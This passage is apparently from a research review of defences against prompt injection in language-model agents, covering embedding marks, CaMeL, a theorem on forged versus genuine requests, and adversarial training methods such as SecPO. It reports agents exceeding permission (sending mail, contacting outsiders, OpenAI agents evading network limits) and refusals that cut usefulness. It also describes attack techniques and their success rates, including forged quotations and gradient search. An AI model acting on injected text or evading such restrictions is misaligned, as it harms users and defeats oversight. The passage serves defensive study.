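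The label does have some causal effect. When the researchers gave an injection's words the embeddings reserved for instructions and changed nothing else, the model obeyed the injection almost twice as often.

Pant and colleagues cite ASIDE as the kind of design to which their theorem doesn't apply. But a developer can train ASIDE on only finitely many wordings too, and its untrusted text still reaches control decisions through attention. If finite training ruled out a secure ordinary model, it would also rule out a secure ASIDE model. And if an unforgeable mark is enough to make the theorem inapplicable, properly handled reserved tokens should be enough too, since they carry the same information about who wrote what.

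An earlier design, *Instructional Segment Embedding* (2024), adds a learned list of numbers to each token's embedding according to the token's role. In the ASIDE team's tests, this made almost no difference to vulnerability to injection on average. The role signal also weakened in later layers, until the classifier did about as well as it did on an ordinary model. *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations* (2025) responds to this kind of problem by also adding the signal at intermediate layers.

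### Optimised attacks on marked data

The main tests of ASIDE used fixed sets of attacks. Segment embeddings have been tested against a mild adaptive attack, in which GPT-4o repeatedly rewrote a prompt to make the model produce a particular word. Adding segment embeddings raised the share of attacks that the model resisted from 65% to 70% with the training data that gave the best results, and from 13% to 35% with weaker training data.

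Penman's method has been through a harder test. It leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains small add-on networks, which alter the model's internal state at the positions of untrusted text in every layer but the first. These changes mark the text as untrusted, and no text can create or remove the mark. The success rate of fixed attacks fell from 99.0% to 0.5% on AlpacaFarm, and from 12.8% to zero on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office tasks for agents with tools.

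An attacker with access to the weights still succeeded on 72% of 50 AlpacaFarm items, using a search guided by the model's gradients. Penman then trained the add-on networks against such attacks for 300 steps, which reduced the success rate to 14%. The attacker could not change the mark in either case, but the model's response to the mark also depends on the marked text, and the search found text that produced the wrong response.

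Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, changed attention itself. Their software gives each token one of four labels for its origin. When the assistant attends to a token labelled untrusted, the model adds a large negative number −δ to the attention score. Attention weights are proportional to the exponential of the score, so the untrusted token's weight relative to the others shrinks by a factor of

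$$e^{-\delta}.$$

If δ were 10, for example, the untrusted token would count about 22,000 times less. A gradient-guided search succeeded 1.4% of the time against the full design, compared with 51% against the undefended model. Most of the protection comes from the attention change. When the team switched it off in the trained Llama model, between 68% and 90% of fixed attacks succeeded, depending on the test set.

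The drawback is that the assistant can hardly read untrusted text. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their design suppresses legitimate content labeled untrusted as strongly as it suppresses an injection. In their training data, only the planted instruction has that label, and the document around it counts as trusted. A real email assistant could not label text this way, because its software would need to know which sentence was the injection, and if it knew that, it could delete the sentence.

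If the whole email were labelled untrusted, the assistant would have little left to summarise. The design would then be close to the trivial solution to injection invariance, in which the output depends only on the instructions. The team's utility test would not detect this because it used only ordinary requests without untrusted documents.

### Enforcement outside the model

A developer can also treat the model that reads the email as untrustworthy. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), divides the work between two models. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. A reading model, which has no access to tools, extracts information from untrusted text when the program asks for it. An interpreter runs the program and stores the results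 as variables.

To summarise the inbox, the program would fetch the messages, pass them to the reading model and display the summaries. It would contain no command to send mail, and the planner would never receive the stranger's message. So the plan depends only on the instructions, but the data can still determine the values the program works with.

As long as the interpreter works correctly, this protection holds for every message the stranger could write, including messages optimised against both models. It covers only actions, so the reading model can't send the tax documents, but it might still obey an injection and return a false summary for the user to read.

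Some plans do need a dangerous command. If the user says "send the report to the address in Bob's email", the program has to send mail, and a forged address would divert the report. CaMeL therefore records where each value came from and who may read it, and the interpreter checks this record against a policy before it calls a tool. These checks are a form of information-flow control, a branch of computer security.

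The policy checks can make a system less useful. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports new runs of CaMeL with and without them. Without the checks, 138 of 141 injections in one category succeeded when the underlying model was MiMo-v2.5. With the checks on, every attack failed, but the system completed far fewer of its ordinary tasks. Randori, another system in the same comparison, achieved near-perfect security without this loss, so information-flow control doesn't necessarily cause it.

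Other recent evaluations also find that defenses reduce utility by an amount that depends on the design and the model. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that agents completed substantially fewer ordinary tasks with CaMeL, and that the reduction varied considerably between models. Extending the protection to messages between agents usually reduced completion only a little further. *Bounded Agents* (2026), which describes a different enforcement layer, reports a loss of 8.6 percentage points on AgentDojo in interactive use. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) achieved utility comparable to CaMeL's without splitting the agent into a planner and a reader.

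Planning in advance becomes harder when the agent can't predict what it will find. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applied the approach to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Its plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo, because the planner had to prepare for many possible states of the screen.

Separating the planner from the reader fails when the task itself tells the agent to follow instructions found in data. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, one task told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planner wrote a program that carried out whatever commands the file contained, so an attacker could get past the separation when the policy checks were off. CaMeL's threat model excludes a similar case, in which a document directs a payment. No division between planner and reader can determine when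 an agent should accept instructions from data.

Tracking the origin of information through a language model is also difficult. If a model reads one trusted and one untrusted document, its answer could depend on both. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that the safe approach is to give the answer the labels of everything the model read. After a few steps, almost every value has every label, and the policy can no longer distinguish between them. The system then needs controlled exceptions, and somebody has to decide when to allow them.

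The guarantee also depends on the policy covering every way an agent can act. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a flaw in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. The agent asked for the user's approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown computers, but the developers had overlooked one harmless-looking network command that an injection could use to leak secrets. In another incident, with no outside attacker, OpenAI's agents got around network restrictions during internal evaluations by using a shared service for downloading software packages, which could make outside requests on their behalf.

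### The comparison with databases and computer memory

CaMeL resembles parameterised queries, which prevent SQL injection, more closely than any of the modified models do, because its planner sets the program before the reading model sees the email. The comparison fails for open-ended work, because an agent following online documentation has to work out its next command from the text it reads, which a database never has to do with a visitor's text.

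Pant and colleagues prefer a comparison with computer memory. Most computers store programs and data in the same memory. In a buffer overflow, an attacker supplies more input than the program has room for. The excess overwrites neighbouring memory, and the processor may run the attacker's data as code. Pant and colleagues see the same flaw in language models, where instructions and data share an embedding space.

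But the history of computing doesn't support the conclusion that shared storage makes attacks unavoidable. Computers still keep programs and data in the same memory, which makes programming mistakes dangerous, but a program that correctly checks the length of its input has no buffer overflow. Memory-safe languages, which Pant and colleagues credit with eliminating this class of bug, run on the same machines.

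The no-execute bit, which the chipmaker AMD introduced in 2003, lets the operating system mark regions of memory as data, and the processor then won't run anything stored there. Penman compares the overlay method to this bit. An attacker can't alter the mark in either case, but the two differ in how the system responds to it. The processor's circuits block any marked data from running, while a language model learns its response from examples, and a gradient-guided search could defeat that response 72% of the time. CaMeL's interpreter is a better equivalent of the processor, since it runs only the commands in the plan.

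Even the no-execute bit did not end attacks on memory, because attackers learned to chain together fragments of code already in the program instead of supplying their own. An attacker can do something similar to an assistant by planting a false fact instead of an instruction, such as a wrong account number in an invoice the user has asked it to pay. The assistant then carries out exactly the steps the user requested and pays the attacker.

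## When a legitimate request and an attack look the same

An invoice with a forged account number can look exactly like a genuine one, so an assistant can't tell from the text which account to pay. Sahar Abdelnabi and Eugene Bagdasarian discuss cases like this in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* and reject the usual description of prompt injection as instructions hidden in data. They argue that an agent acting on its own will always have to obey some attackers or turn away some honest requests. The theorem behind this is correct and has a short proof. What it implies for training depends on what the agent can check and on what counts as an injection. Most of the failures in the paper's experiments have a different cause from the one in the theorem.

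### Contextual integrity

The framework comes from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. The theory holds that whether someone may share information depends on the norms of the setting as well as on the information itself. A doctor may send a patient's diagnosis to a specialist, but not to the patient's employer.

Five parameters describe each flow of information. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply them to any action an agent takes on request, which they treat as a flow from the requester, through the agent, to whoever the action affects. Suppose a user has told an email assistant to handle whatever their accountant needs, and an email arrives asking for the tax documents.

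| Parameter | Question for the agent | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Who is asking? | The accountant, or somebody posing as the accountant |
| Receiver | Who gets the result? | Whoever reads mail at the address given |
| Subject | Whose data or interests are at stake? | The user, and perhaps a spouse who files jointly |
| Information type | What would the agent disclose or do? | Send copies of tax documents |
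| Transmission principle | On what authority? | The user's instruction to help the accountant |

An attacker supplies a false value for one of these parameters, chosen so that the action would be appropriate if the value were true. Older attacks do this too. For example, text that imitates a system message gives a false sender.

An agent can also get all five right and still misjudge whether the action is legitimate, because legitimacy depends partly on whose interests the action serves. An attacker might invent an important client who will leave unless the assistant confirms a meeting today.

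Claims like these are sometimes true. A colleague who writes that the department head has approved a travel refund may have that approval, and an agent that ignores all such claims will fail to help that colleague.

### The pairwise theorem

Suppose a message comes from the accountant's usual address, says that the firm has moved, and asks for the documents to be sent to a new address. In one situation, w⁺, the message is true. In another, w⁻, a forger has taken over the accountant's mailbox and written the same words. Sending the documents is right in w⁺ and wrong in w⁻.

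Let O(w) be everything the agent has to go on when it decides, including the user's instructions, the email, earlier correspondence and the results of any checks. The theorem concerns pairs of situations for which

$$O(w^+) = O(w^-).$$

The agent's behaviour can depend only on what it observes, so it sends the documents with the same probability p in both situations. In w⁻ it acts wrongly with probability p. In w⁺ it wrongly refuses with probability 1 − p. Therefore

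$$\Pr[\text{acts in } w^-] + \Pr[\text{refuses in } w^+] = p + (1-p) = 1.$$

When a legitimate request and an attack give an agent the same input but require different responses, an agent that always responds to that input in the same way is certain to be wrong in at least one of the two situations. Responding at random only divides the error between them, so the probability of error is still a half or more in at least one situation.

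Perfect injection invariance has the same problem when the same inbox contents can call for two different responses. The theorem also gives the exact tradeoff between the two kinds of error.

Real evidence usually distinguishes genuine requests from forgeries only partly. The rates of wrong refusals and wrong actions then add up to at least 1 − TV, where TV is the total variation distance between what the agent observes with genuine requests and what it observes with forgeries. The pairwise theorem is the case where TV is zero. Suppose genuine requests pass some check 99% of the time and forgeries pass it 2% of the time. TV is then 0.97, so the error rates must total at least 3%. An agent that acts when the check passes and refuses otherwise achieves this minimum, with 1% wrong refusals and 2% wrong actions.

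### Choosing between the two errors

Some choices of p can still be better than others under the theorem. Suppose a wrong action costs $10,000 and a wrong refusal costs $5, perhaps because the accountant has to make a phone call. If a share q of these emails is forged, the average loss per email is $10,000q for an agent that always acts and $5(1 − q) for one that always refuses.

If one email in 1,000 is a forgery, acting loses an average of $10 per email and refusing loses about $5, so the agent should refuse. If one in 10,000 is a forgery, acting loses $1 and refusing still loses about $5, so the agent should act. The two losses are equal when one email in 2,001 is a forgery. At any other forgery rate, choosing randomly between acting and refusing loses more on average than always taking the better option, because the expected loss is linear in the probability of acting.

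However, attackers can change q. Suppose a company receives 10,000 genuine requests of this kind a year, and refusing them all would cost it $50,000, as much as five successful forgeries. Once attackers notice that the company's agent acts on such emails, they have a reason to send more, and each one costs them almost nothing. A developer who measured one forgery in 10,000 before the launch can't assume the rate will hold afterwards.

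By the same numbers, a check that always gave the right answer would be worth up to about $5 per email at the higher rate of forgery, but only $1 at the lower rate. An automatic check could easily cost that little, but ten minutes of the user's time would cost more. The developer can also reduce the loss from a wrong action, for instance by delaying payments for a day so that somebody can cancel them.

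### What verification can settle

The theorem applies only if an indistinguishable pair exists, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say they haven't proved that every deployment contains one. A corollary extends the result to every set of checks available to an agent, but it assumes that some pair remains indistinguishable under each set. They argue for this assumption informally, on the grounds that an attacker can invent unlimited circumstances and each way of verifying claims covers only some of them.

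If an attacker could have written all of a text, reading it more carefully can't establish where it came from. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) therefore treats claimed and authenticated origins separately. A digital signature is one way to authenticate a message. The accountant's software computes the signature from the message and a private key, and the recipient's software checks it with the matching public key. Someone who has taken over the mailbox but doesn't have the private key can't produce a valid signature for a new message.

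A signature shows who wrote a message but not whether the message is true. If a colleague signs an email saying that the department head approved a refund, the agent still needs the department head's signature or an entry in the company's expense system to confirm the approval. Many everyday claims, such as that a client is impatient, have no such record.

The agent also has to act on the result of the check. Kawada and Kellis tested how twelve language models use answers offered from outside. In problems with logical constraints, models that had correctly judged an offered answer to be wrong still adopted it in 93% to 100% of cases. These were reasoning problems, not injections, but they show that a model can recognise an error and still accept it. Better training might correct that failure, but it can't make up for a missing check.

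### The paired emails

For their first experiment, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian built 4,200 pairs of business emails. The two emails in each pair differed in only one clause, which either claimed that somebody had already authorised the assistant to reply or only mentioned that a reply from the assistant would be fine. The assistant had a tool for sending mail, and the user either asked only for a summary or gave permission to reply.

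Two detectors from Meta, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, had only the email to distinguish the versions. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a random email with the claim than to a random email without it. The detectors' AUROCs were 0.43 and 0.59, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

This is weak evidence that attacks and legitimate requests look the same. The versions differ by a clause that a person could point to, and the detectors targeted typical injections, which the dataset excludes. The detectors also lacked the most important information, the user's request. Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026) stress in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* that whether an instruction is malicious depends on the user's request and the surrounding text, yet most detectors judge the text alone. In the paired emails, the user's request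 determines what the assistant should do. Whichever version it reads, the assistant should send nothing if the user wants only a summary, and should reply if the user permits it.

Two models with access to the user's request also did badly. SecAlign-70B is Llama-3.3-70B after further training to resist injection.

| How often each model sent an email | Llama-3.3-70B | SecAlign-70B |
|---|---|---|
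| User wants only a summary, email makes no claim | 49.8% | 85.1% |
| User wants only a summary, email claims authority | 54.0% | 88.2% |
| User permits a reply, email makes no claim | 97.3% | 99.7% |
| User permits a reply, email claims authority | 97.7% | 99.8% |

The claim of authority raised the rate of wrongly sent emails by only three or four percentage points. Most of the errors would have happened without it, because the models often treated a request for a summary as permission to reply. The assistant's standing instructions to send mail directly whenever appropriate, without writing a draft or asking the user, probably contributed.

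Training against injection made this worse. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that it may have taught SecAlign to resist only familiar patterns of attack. Or the training may have been based on a simpler setting in which the model should never take outside action, which conflicts with instructions that sometimes allow it. Either way, the theorem doesn't explain the result, because the assistant could have been right every time by following the user's request.

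A second test used 4,300 injections that people wrote for a public competition. The user asked for a summary and for a warning about anything suspicious. Neither model sent any mail, but Llama flagged 89.8% of the injections and SecAlign only 54.6%.

One would expect training towards injection invariance to cause a fall of this kind, because it rules out warning about an injected instruction as well as obeying it. Users who want to know about attacks therefore lose the model's warnings, although a separate detector could supply them.

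### An attacker who revises

In an experiment from the paper, one copy of Claude Sonnet 4.6 attacked another. The attacker had the assistant's standing instructions. It wrote an email, received a judge's comments on the assistant's response and tried again, for up to 15 rounds in each of three runs. The user had asked only for a summary, so any email the assistant sent counted as a success. The attacker succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, while the original emails succeeded in only one (0.67%). Its first email was enough in 61.4% of cases. Without further changes, the best emails also succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro 92.6% of the time, GPT-5.2 89.3% of the time and GPT-5.4 63.3% of the time.

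In the most common successful attack, the stranger's email quoted a forged earlier message from the user, and the assistant treated the quotation as the user's own instruction.

The 96.7% is evidence of very poor judgement about where a message came from, but it doesn't indicate how often real requests and real attacks are identical. The test counted every sent email as a failure, which makes sense only if the user's actual request decides the matter, and by that standard the assistant had all the information it needed. One could still argue that the attack was indistinguishable from a real request, since users do sometimes write messages like the quoted one and this assistant could not look them up. But if a genuine quotation would have made sending appropriate, the test should have included genuine ones and penalised the assistant for ignoring them. An ordinary email system could also have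 searched the user's sent mail for the quoted message, and the ban on asking the user removed the simplest check.

In a variant, the attacker was allowed to argue but not to invent authorisation, and the assistant had instructions to check with the user when in doubt. These attacks rarely worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6 but succeeded 79.0% of the time against GPT-5.2. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian treat this figure as illustrative because the attacking model often broke the rule by claiming that the user had agreed.

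### Failures without an attacker

Two further experiments involved no attack. In 300 conversations, a user let the assistant handle certain requests from a colleague, and the colleague later asked for something beyond that permission. When this request came immediately, the models carried it out in about a third of cases. When it followed between one and ten ordinary requests, they did so less often:

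| Model | No earlier requests | After earlier requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.9% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.2% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.2% | 24.5% |

The models still carried out more than 90% of permitted requests, so they hadn't simply become more reluctant to act. The earlier requests gave them examples of what the user had meant. An attacker could also supply those examples, and might behave well at first to widen what the assistant treats as permitted.

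Some of these errors are open to dispute. In one of the paper's examples, the user allows the assistant to create or update tasks whenever a certain colleague asks. A request to mark a task as high priority supposedly goes too far, but many people would call that an update. The theorem takes the correct answer as given, so it can't resolve disagreements about what the user permitted.

In the last experiment, a colleague used one email thread to request both an internal action that the user had authorised, such as updating a record, and a message to an outside contact, which the user had not approved. When the user had described only what the assistant was allowed to do, GPT-5.2 contacted the outsider in 65% of 100 scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user also said that outside communication needed their approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for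 the other two models.

One extra sentence from the user therefore removed the problem for two of the three models. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian note that users often delegate more vaguely than this. A boundary that is too broad will also block useful work. But a vague instruction is much easier to fix than two situations that nobody can tell apart.

### Narrow and broad definitions of injection

Chen and colleagues exclude these cases from their definition of prompt injection and cite Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's paper as an example of what they leave out. In their version of the problem, the agent receives a label for each part of its input and should never follow instructions in the parts labelled untrusted.

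The pairwise theorem does not apply under this narrow definition. It requires two situations that look the same to the agent but have different correct answers. Here, an action is appropriate only if the trusted text authorises it, and the agent can see that text, so situations that look the same always have the same correct answer. A model could in principle satisfy the definition completely, and any remaining failures would come from its training or design.

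The drawback is that the agent must ignore some legitimate requests. *AgentDyn* (2026), a set of test tasks for agents, includes helpful third-party instructions, such as a checkout page asking the customer to log in first, because real environments are full of them. According to the paper, earlier benchmarks contained few of these, so a defence could appear both secure and useful by ignoring every outside instruction.

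Chen and colleagues distinguish three aims for an agent that encounters injected text. The agent can disregard the text altogether, process it without obeying it, as when it translates an email that contains a command, or follow an instruction in the data if it is consistent with what the user asked for. They train for the first aim and describe reliably following only the consistent instructions as an open problem. The pairwise theorem applies to this problem because a forged request from the accountant is just as consistent with the user's wishes as a genuine one.

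The labels can also be wrong. Chen and colleagues list "an email from someone you know" among the inputs that are usually clear to trust. If the software labels the accountant's address as trusted and a forger takes over the mailbox, the model will obey the forger because it was trained to follow trusted input. The legitimate request and the attack still look the same, but whoever assigns the labels, rather than the model, now has to tell them apart.

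Other definitions fall in between. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) counts an instruction as indirect injection only if it comes from an unauthorised source and the resulting action conflicts with the user's task. Under this definition, the request to log in at a checkout is harmless. But an agent that follows it has to judge whether each action fits the task, and the action requested by a good forgery will appear to fit.

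*Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) defines injection by whether the source of a text has authority over the decision it tries to influence, whether or not the text contains an instruction. In one case, a user asks an agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and to take the refund amount from the platform's order record. The record allows $899.99, but the buyer claims $1,074.99 in their evidence. This claim is an injection because the buyer has no authority to set the amount. If the user had asked only for the buyer's reasons, a false statement about the damage would be misinformation rather than injection, because the buyer is the right source for that answer.

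In all 90 cases of their benchmark, the user's request names a source that settles the matter, so the theorem doesn't apply. Yet attacks succeeded 17.0% of the time on average across five undefended models. When the two most resistant models openly rejected a false claim, they almost always cited the source the user had named, so current models can use this kind of information. However, two annotators who reviewed 111 draft cases disagreed in about 15% of them about whether the request settled the decision against the attacker.

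Whether training faces a theoretical limit therefore depends on whose requests the assistant should act on. If it should take orders only from its user, this theorem sets no limit. If it should also act on honest requests from other people, training can't remove the errors that remain when no available check can tell those requests from forged ones. People want both kinds of assistant, and an experiment on one kind doesn't refute a claim about the other.

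### People and external safeguards

The proof applies to more than language models, since the probability p could describe a trained network, a few lines of ordinary software or a clerk in an accounts department. A clerk who saw the same email and the same records would have the same total error. Chen and colleagues similarly note that people, too, can fall for attacks that rely on misleading information.

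A clerk often does better in practice because they have more information. They may remember that the accountant was on holiday last week, or call a number they already have on file. Either adds to O(w) and may distinguish the two situations. An agent with access to a calendar and a telephone could do the same.

Moving the decision out of the model doesn't avoid the theorem either. A program that misuses its authority on behalf of somebody who has none is called a confused deputy, and *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) describes prompt injection as an instance of this problem. The usual remedy is to check who is asking before the program acts. A system such as CaMeL can enforce that check reliably, but if its policy permits sending documents to any address supplied by the accountant's mailbox, it will also permit the forger's address. If the policy forbids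 this, the system will refuse the real accountant. In the refund benchmark and its companion environments, CaMeL reduced successful attacks to 1.3%, but Zhang, Bertran and colleagues found that it completed only 13.3% of the ordinary tasks, compared with 95.3% for undefended agents. The theorem didn't require a loss that large, because a correct answer was available in every case.

*DelegateGuard* (2026) gives a related proof about software that limits what one agent may delegate to another. It shows that a monitor that checks the purpose and destination of each action, but not the content or amount of data, cannot prevent a leak to a destination that is both authorised and visible to outsiders. Such a monitor cannot distinguish a permitted message that contains a secret from one that doesn't. The paper proposes giving the system more to observe by adding content monitoring and explicit approval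 for releasing data.

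## What training against injection has achieved

If an assistant should take instructions only from its user, the trusted text always determines the right answer, so training could in principle make it resist every injection. The best open training method of 2025 stopped most standard attacks but very few that were adapted to it. A method from October 2026 reduced the success rate of the most effective of three adaptive attacks from 94% to 13%, with almost no measured loss of ordinary ability.

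### Ranking the sources of instructions

Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the instruction hierarchy in 2024. It ranks the parts of a conversation by how far the model should trust them. The system message from the model's provider comes first, then the user, then whatever the model's tools return. OpenAI later added a rank for developers between the system message and the user. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, express the rule in terms of sets. The i-th role from the top allows a set of responses Cᵢ, and Bᵢ is the set that is still acceptable once the model has taken that role into account:

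$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1}\cap C_i & \text{if this set is not empty,}\\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

An instruction from a lower role therefore counts only if some response can satisfy it together with everything above it.

Read literally, this rule doesn't protect the email assistant. The assistant can both summarise the inbox and forward the tax documents, so the stranger's request doesn't conflict with the user's. The assistant will ignore the stranger's request only if a higher-ranking message forbids sending mail, or if it has learned in training that text from tools carries no authority.

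StruQ, an early method by Sizhe Chen, David Wagner and others, trains models to ignore instructions in untrusted data. It puts this data in a separate message type and fine-tunes the model on examples where the data contains planted instructions. The planted instructions were fairly simple and were not adapted to the model.

Meta-SecAlign (2025) also uses a separate message type, but it trains on preferences. Each training example contains one input and two responses, and training makes one response more likely and the other less likely. Chen and colleagues describe how to build these examples without human labelling. The developer takes an ordinary exercise, with an instruction and some data, and picks a second exercise at random. The developer then uses a fixed template to insert the second exercise's instruction at the beginning or end of the first exercise's data.

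The undefended model answers each exercise separately. Its answer to the original exercise becomes the good response, and its answer to the inserted one becomes the bad response. If the original exercise asks for a program that finds prime numbers and the inserted one asks for an anagram, the model learns to write the program and leave out the anagram.

This worked well against attacks that resembled the template. After Chen and colleagues applied Meta-SecAlign to Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, six fixed attack templates together succeeded on 2.9% of SEP items, down from 98.9%. But adaptive attacks had already succeeded against Meta-SecAlign more than 95% of the time in 2025.

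### IH-Challenge and excessive refusals

IH-Challenge, which OpenAI released in March 2026, is a set of tasks for training models to follow the instruction hierarchy through reinforcement learning. The model tries several answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely.

Guo and colleagues designed their training tasks to avoid some common problems. A model may fail a task because the task is hard rather than because the model obeyed the wrong role, so they made the tasks very easy apart from the conflict between roles. For example, the system message may require the answer to contain a certain word. A language model used as a judge can give high scores to bad answers, so they graded each task with a short Python program instead.

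A model can also score well by refusing whenever something like a password appears. One family of tasks therefore consists of harmless requests that look forbidden. For example, the system message might give a password and say it is not confidential, and the model fails if it refuses to reveal the password.

The developer writes the higher-ranking message and the grader in advance but leaves the lower-ranking message blank. During training, an attacking model without safety guardrails writes the missing message, tries it on the current version of the model being trained, checks the grader's result and revises the message until it stops or its budget runs out. The attacking model doesn't learn, but its attacks tend to become harder because they have to succeed against a model that is improving.

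OpenAI applied this training to GPT-5-Mini. Average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. In most of these tests, however, the user's instructions conflict with the developer's or with the system message, which is closer to jailbreaking than to injection. On OpenAI's internal set of injections against agents, robustness rose from 44% to 100%. On CyberSecEval 2, a public test, it rose only from 88% to 91%.

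The internal set contains fixed attacks, so the perfect score doesn't show how the model would do against an attacker who adapts. OpenAI also paid 127 people to attack the models on IH-Challenge tasks and let them revise their attempts. Their success rate fell from 36.2% before the training to 11.7% after it, even though they made an average of 52 attempts per task against the trained model, up from 33.

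Guo and colleagues also trained a version without the harmless requests that look forbidden.

| Average score | All tasks | Without the harmless look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 94.1% | 95.7% |
| Avoiding needless refusals | 95.0% | 83.1% |
| Safety | 95.7% | 97.4% |
| Helpfulness in the safety tests | 77.3% | 61.3% |

Including the harmless requests improved the refusal score by 12 points and helpfulness by 16, but it reduced robustness by 1.6 percentage points, so a developer who measured only robustness would have left them out.

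The full training left scores on science and mathematics almost unchanged, but the model's win rate against OpenAI's older o1 model in ordinary chat fell from 71% to 66%, and a measure of whether users like its style fell from 0.46 to 0.40. Training on short, artificial tasks may have caused these losses, in which case a model could be made robust without them.

### The anchor in the training loss

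SecPO, the method from October 2026, starts from a flaw that Chen and colleagues found in Meta-SecAlign's loss, the formula that training minimises. Write y₊ for the good response, y₋ for the bad one, f for the model in training and f₀ for the undefended model. As before, s is the trusted instructions, d is the clean data and d′ is the same data with an injection. Meta-SecAlign uses a loss called direct preference optimisation (DPO), which is −log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ) and

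$$m=\beta\left[\log\frac{f(y_+\mid s,d')}{f(y_-\mid s,d')}-\log\frac{f_0(y_+\mid s,d')}{f_0(y_-\mid s,d')}\right].$$

The first logarithm measures how strongly the model in training prefers the good response, and the second measures how strongly the undefended model preferred it. The constant β was 0.1 in these experiments.

DPO therefore measures progress relative to the undefended model. Under idealised conditions, minimising its loss is equivalent to maximising a reward for good responses minus a penalty for moving away from the undefended model's behaviour on the same input. In ordinary preference training, this penalty helps the model keep its general abilities. But on an injected input, the undefended model often obeys the injection, and the penalty keeps the trained model close to that behaviour.

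Suppose the undefended model is e²⁰ times as likely to give the bad response to an injected email as the good one, so its log ratio is −20. Once training has made the two responses equally likely, the first logarithm is 0 and m = 0.1 × 20 = 2. An example's influence on training is proportional to σ(−m), which has fallen to 0.12. The email has therefore lost most of its influence on DPO training while the model is still as likely to give the bad response as the good one.

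Chen and colleagues replace the anchor with the ideal model that they use to define security and utility, which they call an oracle:

$$f_{\text{oracle}}(\cdot\mid s,d')=f_0(\cdot\mid s,d).$$

Although nobody has such a model, the developer can compute the right-hand side for every training example. SecPO uses these probabilities in the margin:

$$m=\beta\left[\log\frac{f(y_+\mid s,d')}{f(y_-\mid s,d')}-\log\frac{f_0(y_+\mid s,d)}{f_0(y_-\mid s,d)}\right].$$

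The only change is that the undefended model is now given d instead of d′. In the example, nothing in the clean email prompts the bad response, so suppose the good response is e¹⁰⁰ times as likely as the bad one under the undefended model. When the two responses are equally likely in the model being trained, m is now −10, and the example has nearly its full influence. The influence falls to 0.12 only once the model being trained makes the good response e¹²⁰ times as likely as the bad one.

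For a given example, the DPO and SecPO losses change the model in the same direction but by different amounts. SecPO gives more weight to examples in which the injection changed the undefended model's preference most. A higher learning rate would not have this effect, because it would scale every example equally. In a comparison on Llama 3.1 8B with the same fixed attacks, DPO lowered the average log-probability of the bad responses to about −400, and SecPO to about −700. These figures cover only specific bad responses, and a model could obey an injection in many other words.

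The proof that SecPO approaches the intended optimum assumes unlimited data and model capacity. It also assumes that preferences contain a particular kind of randomness, whereas in the training data the good response always wins. Chen and colleagues acknowledge they haven't shown that their data fit this assumption. When the good response always wins, both losses keep falling as m grows, so neither reaches a minimum at any finite m. The anchor then determines how soon the pressure on each example weakens, and the effect of that has to be measured experimentally.

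### Searching for attacks during training

Meta-SecAlign was also trained on weak attacks. The obvious remedy is adversarial training, in which a search program attacks the current model and the model is then trained on the attacks it finds. Chen and colleagues judged that training a dedicated attacking model alongside the defender would be almost infeasible outside large AI companies. Gradient-guided search, another way to find attacks, took about a minute of GPU time per example.

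They used a method called PAIR instead, in which one language model, the attacker, writes injections and another, the judge, scores the results. Each exercise runs for 30 rounds. In each round, the attacker proposes eight versions of the injection, and the model in training responds to each. The judge rates how far each response went towards the injected task and suggests improvements. The best of the 240 attempts goes into the training example. With 19,157 exercises, this comes to about 4.6 million attempts. For Llama 3.1 8B, the run took 18 hours on 16 Nvidia H200 chips.

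The team saved the attacks and reused them to train Qwen3.6-27B without searching for new ones. The table gives attack success rates for that model on SEP's single questions and AgentDojo's office tasks.

| Adaptive attack | Undefended | Meta-SecAlign | DPO with searched attacks | SecPO with searched attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP, genetic search, 800 attempts | 100% | 93.7% | 60.9% | 13.3% |
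| SEP, tree search, 800 attempts | 100% | 90.1% | 46.5% | 12.5% |
| SEP, trained attacker, 10 attempts | 98.1% | 94.0% | 6.5% | 1.8% |
| AgentDojo, genetic search, 800 attempts | 81.3% | 78.8% | – | 8.8% |

The team did not use any of the attack programs in the table during training. Training also included no agent tasks, so the AgentDojo result shows that the protection carries over to a different kind of work. Stronger training attacks and the new loss both contributed. On Llama 3.1 8B, the genetic search succeeded 89.1% of the time against Meta-SecAlign, 29.2% against the model trained on searched attacks with DPO, and 12.3% against the model trained on searched attacks with SecPO.

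The AgentDojo figure of 8.8% is seven successes in 80 tasks, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 17%. Even 17% is far below Meta-SecAlign's 79% (63 successes in 80). Both results come from tests that repeated the user's request as an extra defence.

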